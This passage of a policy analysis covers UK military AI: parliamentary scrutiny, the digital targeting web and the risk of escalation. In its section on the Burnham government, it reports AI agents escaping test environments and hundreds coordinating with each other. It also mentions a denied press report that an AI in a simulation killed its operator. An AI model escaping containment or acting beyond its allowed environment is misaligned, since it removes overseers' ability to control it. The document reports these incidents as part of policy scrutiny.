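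More speakers worried about too much caution. Lord Stevens of Birmingham said the message to the Royal Navy should be to "proceed with speed", and that Parliament should encourage the Navy to take more risks in trials. The Earl of Erroll feared that hostile states would use international law to constrain countries that obey it, and thought parliamentary scrutiny was too slow for the technology.

Earl Attlee made the best argument on this side, which was that a country fighting for survival will use drones that choose their own targets if it can. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can choose its own target still works when the link fails. He took no comfort in this, and also described a drone attacking an enemy unit that had plainly given up, with its tanks parked in the open and its soldiers sitting around campfires, because the drone's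 software could not recognise what an officer would see at once.

Attlee's argument is persuasive for a war that has already started, but much less so in the weeks before one, when a government is still trying to avoid fighting and can accept losing a drone.

Newspapers had reported that an AI system in an American simulation had killed its own operator, but when the committee asked the United States about this, it was told that it had never happened. Lord Hamilton, who wanted Britain to embrace AI, regretted that nobody could learn from such cases, since airlines share their accident reports and flying is safer as a result. Armed forces would be reluctant to tell rivals how their weapons fail, but he suggested that allies could share this information with each other.

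The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, did not mention escalation.

| Point | Raised by | Minto's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether faster analysis leads to escalation | Baroness Hodgson | None |
| Emergency channels between states | Viscount Waverley | None |
| A way to keep the subject under review | Lord Mitchell | No structure, though he welcomed challenge from Parliament |
| How people will stay accountable for autonomous weapons | Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent | The ministry would publish rules later in 2024 |
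| Undue caution | Lord Houghton | AI was essential to keep an edge over adversaries |
| Appetite for risk in trials | Lord Stevens | It was an important consideration |

He did describe a policy on dangerous uses of military AI. Britain would develop standards with its allies, and it would identify and expose states that used AI irresponsibly. Both parts assume, as the written reply did, that the danger comes from others. He also said that the ministry had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start, but he did not say whether anyone checked them for the risk of escalation.

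### After a special inquiry committee dissolves

Lord Mitchell told the House that he had pushed hard for a formal mechanism to keep the committee's findings up to date, and that the government had "totally ignored this request". When any special inquiry committee closes, its recommendations and the government's reply stay on the public record, but nobody has the job of pursuing the recommendations. The department does not have to report what it has done in response.

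Several bodies can take up an old recommendation if they choose:

- The Lords Liaison Committee can ask a department for an update and hold a hearing. Its follow-up to the 2018 report on AI led to a new report in December 2020.
- The Lords International Relations and Defence Committee is permanent and can open an inquiry of its own.
- The Commons Defence Committee examines the ministry's spending, administration and policy, and can question ministers who sit in the Commons.
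- The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has members from both Houses and can look across departments, which suits a subject divided between the ministry and the Foreign Office.
- Any member of either House can ask a written question, as Lord West did about nuclear command.

None of them has to do it, and the Liaison Committee is not known to have followed up the report on AI weapons. Follow-up became less likely when Labour won the general election 11 weeks after the debate, because the new ministers had not written the reply. They did inherit the policy, and in January 2025 Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour member of the Commons Defence Committee, said the new government had given no sign of departing significantly from the old government's main documents on defence AI.

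### What the Commons Defence Committee examined

The Commons Defence Committee was in the best position to continue the Lords committee's work. One of its subcommittees opened an inquiry into defence AI in December 2023, 13 days after the Lords report. In February and March 2024, around the time the government replied to that report, the subcommittee questioned James Cartlidge, Paul Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the same three witnesses who had given the ministry's evidence to the Lords. It also heard from James Black of RAND Europe and had Kenneth Payne as its specialist adviser. Black and Payne had both told the Lords how AI might escalate a conflict.

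But the subcommittee had agreed not to duplicate the Lords inquiry. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) explains that the subcommittee did not invite evidence on the safe, reliable and accountable use of AI because the Lords had considered it "in great detail". Its chapters cover the AI industry, the ministry's organisation, procurement, data, skills and work with allies. This division of work was reasonable, except that the Lords committee had already closed, which left no committee in either House to examine escalation.

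The MPs mainly complained that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly. They found a gap between its rhetoric and its actions, and urged it to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development. Adopting AI faster would not necessarily make a war move faster.

When Lewell-Buck presented the findings to the Commons, Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether anyone would bring the two reports together. According to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), she replied that her colleagues had taken note of the Lords' work and wanted progress within a strong ethical framework, with a "human in the loop". She did not promise any joint work. Another Liberal Democrat, Helen Maguire, asked when the government would turn the Lords' findings into policy, and Lewell-Buck said this was "way above my pay grade".

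Cartlidge, by then in opposition, urged the committee not to ignore ethics because he thought Britain should keep "maximum freedom of operation" and avoid new definitions of autonomy that might limit its forces. He was asking MPs to resist what the Lords had recommended.

Lewell-Buck also admitted that her subcommittee had not received all the information it wanted and still had no clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI. MPs can't ask useful questions about how a system affects a crisis if they don't know it exists.

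The government responded in April 2025 and the inquiry closed that September. Later hearings dealt with the new plans for the armed forces. In March 2026, witnesses told the Defence Committee how delays to the ministry's investment plan were affecting industry. The committee took further evidence in July, but there is no known inquiry into escalation.

### What the digital targeting web connects

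In June 2025 the government published the Strategic Defence Review, led by Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO. The review called for much wider use of AI and autonomy and for a digital targeting web by 2027. The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations.

The web will be a set of connected computer services. In a 2026 briefing, POST, Parliament's science and technology office, described the web's three parts. Sensors, such as radars, satellites and drones, detect a possible threat. "Deciders" work out what it is and choose a response. "Effectors" carry out the response, usually with a weapon. At present, information often gets stuck in one armed service's computers, and staff have to move it by hand.

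The briefing gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a warship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and shoots some down. The ship's data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send a fighter jet after the rest. In the second, a ground radar picks up a possible enemy tank. The system shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the sighting, and the software proposes the best weapon within reach.

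These cases carry different risks of escalation. The drones are already attacking, so a quick response stops an attack. The tank may be doing nothing. That makes little difference during a war, but before one the tank might be on exercise on its own side of a border, and the drone observing it might have to cross that border to get a clear look.

Each service is building its own part. The Army's is Project Asgard, which it tried out in Estonia in 2025. The Navy has a "Maritime Fighting Web", and the RAF has Nexus, which passes information between aircraft and ground units. All of them depend on a separate programme to modernise the ministry's networks, the Digital Backbone, which is behind schedule.

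The ministry has been vague about how much the digital targeting web will speed up targeting. Officials working on it want British forces by 2030 to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The ministry's brief to companies asks for a shorter targeting process but doesn't specify a time in minutes. The closest figure is the Army's aim for Asgard, reported in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) as becoming "ten times more lethal", but faster targeting is only one way to increase lethality.

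The web's cost is also hard to establish. In 2025 ministers announced more than £1 billion. In June 2026 they told the Commons they would invest "nearly £2 billion", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*. In *UK DIP 2026*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) reported that £1.8 billion of this was additional money. But *DefTech and the DIP*, from the technology trade body techUK, lists a further £740 million for the web and gives £1.8 billion as the total for the Digital Backbone. Most likely, the £740 million comes on top of the first £1 billion or so, which would bring the web's total to about £1.8 billion and fit what ministers told the Commons.

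The government promised to deliver a basic working version in 2026. Soldiers used the web as part of Asgard on an exercise in May. In November, RUSI judged that it had made significant progress but that gaps remained.

### The case for speed

The ministry's case starts with the war in Ukraine, where vehicles and guns that stay still soon come under attack. They therefore move, and a strike based on an hour-old sighting may miss. Ukraine's Delta system connects sensors and weapons much as the British web would. POST reports the Ukrainian government's claim that Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The Commons Defence Committee found that both sides in the war were using AI, and warned that Britain would lose military advantage if it did not adapt.

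Russia has learned from the same war. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the brief to companies, includes a scenario in which British commanders in the Arctic face an enemy that has become much better at finding targets through recent fighting. If that enemy can find and strike a British unit in ten minutes and the British need an hour, the British unit will probably be destroyed before it can fire, and critics of faster targeting seldom say what soldiers in that position should do instead.

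Speed may also make up for small numbers. Lord Stevens told the Lords that AI could act as a "force multiplier" for a navy that he thought too small. Britain could not quickly build more ships, aircraft or guns, but a web that lets any of them use any sensor's data makes each one more useful.

Better information can also prevent mistakes. In another of the ministry's scenarios, a British brigade crossing an obstacle in contested territory uses its drones and vehicles to see where friendly troops are. The Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 might not have fired if they had known the aircraft was friendly.

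The ministry expects faster reactions to deter attacks, which is the argument most relevant to escalation. If Russian commanders believed that NATO could destroy an invading column within minutes of its crossing the border, they might never send it, which would avert the crisis.

This kind of deterrence depends on which targets the web puts at risk. Russia can avoid losing an invading column by not invading. But a web that can find tanks quickly can also find air defences, command posts and perhaps mobile missile launchers, and Russian leaders might fear losing those even if they did not invade. In a crisis, that fear would give them a reason to fire first. Burgess Laird made this argument in general terms in 2020, and the ministry has not answered it in its published plans for the web.

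Some in the ministry doubt that the targeting web is such a big change. UK Defence Journal described a study that found no consensus within British defence. One senior policymaker said modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. If that is right, the web adds less danger than critics fear and less advantage than ministers have promised.

### Safeguards in the ministry's plans

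The Challenge Book runs to nearly 50 pages and mentions the danger of a misunderstanding once, in a scenario where political tension is rising and an adversary is massing forces near NATO's borders. A British-led headquarters must combine data from several countries and direct allied forces "whilst effectively mitigating the risk of miscalculation". The ministry does not explain how to mitigate that risk. The scenario's requirements are that targeting data should flow quickly between allies, follow NATO standards and stay secure.

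The ministry's requirement to pass British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon could itself increase the risk. If a British sensor misidentified a civilian convoy as a missile unit, the ally's forces might fire on it, and each government might have assumed that the other had checked the target.

The ministry does require people to stay "in the loop", but the sentence that says so is badly written. It says humans should remain there "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally leaves the decisions to the machine. The ministry surely meant the opposite, since the same page describes human operators checking the software's output against the rules of engagement. The ministry should still correct the sentence, because companies will design products from this document.

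That page also describes AI redirecting surveillance drones by itself. Perhaps because no weapon is involved, the ministry did not ask for a person to approve each move. But a drone that turns towards a border to follow a suspicious vehicle can still look like the start of an attack, as Arden's stray drone did to Belmark.

How long a commander has to think matters more than whether a commander is present. Suppose an attack now takes 60 minutes to arrange: 25 to move the data, 15 to find a suitable weapon and 20 for the commander to decide. If the targeting web cuts the first two steps to a minute each, the total falls to 22 minutes and the commander still has 20 to decide. That would give the ministry most of the speed it wants. But the Challenge Book also asks for tools that help people make "critical decisions within shorter timeframes", so the ministry wants to shorten the commander's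 20 minutes too.

A larger number of targets would also leave less time to judge each one. An officer who approves 12 attacks an hour has five minutes for each. If the targeting web proposes ten times as many and staffing stays the same, the officer has 30 seconds for each, slightly more than the 20 seconds that troubled Baroness Hodgson. The study in UK Defence Journal warned that setting a goal for the number of attacks in a given time could displace human judgement. The ministry could employ more officers, but RUSI's paper lists a shortage of digital skills among the obstacles to the web.

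Two of the ministry's requirements would help reduce the risk of escalation. It wants permanent records of how each decision came about, which would let a government show an angry neighbour that a strike was a mistake. It also wants to connect the web to simulations for training and for testing new weapons, provided the simulations do not affect live operations. That condition is important because in November 1979 a training program put a simulated Soviet missile attack on the screens of the American warning centre, and officers there took it for a real one.

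The ministry asks companies to use simulations to refine procedures and rehearse missions. Simulations could also show how an adversary might interpret a faster British force, if the ministry asked for that. The published document leaves out secret details, so a fuller treatment of escalation may exist, but Parliament has not been told of one.

### Military AI under the Burnham government

Britain has had three defence secretaries since the spring of 2026. John Healey resigned, Dan Jarvis briefly succeeded him, and Wes Streeting took over under Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer. The policy on military AI has continued, and Burnham's government has added two international agreements to it.

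On 24 August, on his first trip abroad as prime minister, Burnham agreed a partnership that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Britain is the first foreign partner to have access and will be able to train its military AI on battlefield data. On 22 September, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, intended to help the two countries' forces work together more easily.

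The Ukrainian data should make British software much better at recognising Russian equipment under trees, in mud and through smoke, conditions that the artificial pictures Copinger-Symes described to the Lords can't fully reproduce. But the data all comes from a full-scale war, where a column of Russian vehicles near the front is almost always a threat. A similar column near the Estonian border may be on an annual exercise. Software trained on this data could identify every vehicle in that column correctly and still mislead a commander about what they were about to do.

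On 7 September, between the two agreements, the government made a statement to Parliament about AI agents that had acted in ways nobody intended. Some had escaped from test environments, and in one case hundreds had coordinated with one another. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but warned that AI could become a serious risk to national security if its abilities grew faster than the means of controlling it.

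The statement mentions defence only as a source of funding, with the Defence Investment Plan providing £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one that will respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not discuss weapons or the targeting web. The ministry still had reason to note that some of the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, kept treating their environment as simulated after they had reached the real internet. Armed forces that connect exercises to live networks need to be sure that their software will not make the same mistake.

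Ministers' written answers have added little. The known answers from 2025 and 2026 concern nuclear command, the ministry's general rules on AI, and international regulation. Ministers are not known to have said in a published answer whether officials have assessed how the targeting web could affect a crisis. Any member could ask, and ministers could answer without revealing how the web works.

### The critics

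Most outside critics have focused on civilians and human control. Drone Wars UK objected in 2025 that Asgard's purpose was to vastly increase the speed of lethal strikes. Its headline, *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, presents this as a break with earlier practice. Maria Eagle, then procurement minister, had called Asgard "the future of warfare" at its presentation.

The American strike on a school in Minab, during the war with Iran that began in February 2026, gave the critics a much stronger example. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, American officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the system they used to select targets. The data about the site was reportedly out of date, and nobody noticed. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence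 behind a target for anything that should rule it out.

Minab is a fair warning for Britain because people were in the loop and still missed the error. A faster system leaves people less time to question old information. An error like this can also cause a crisis with a country outside the war, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did in 1999.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticised the ministry for secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Overton's second article, *Autonomous military targeting*, added that the ministry fails to record the civilian harm its operations cause. This weakens the ministry's claim that AI will make strikes more precise, because nobody can confirm an improvement without that record.

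Cole and Wilkinson are closer to the committee's concern. They accept that AI brings real advantages and do not want Britain to stop using it. But they argue that Britain needs mandatory testing and more openness about how it uses AI, and that rapid investment without these "may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver". They also worry about dependence on American technology, which some British policymakers fear Washington could switch off.

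Specialists who favour the targeting web have also asked for restraint. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards, and delegating more authority so that officers do not have to wait for permission from above. Delegation makes sense in a war with thousands of targets a day. It is risky in a crisis, because a junior officer may understand the target but not know that ministers are talking to the other side.
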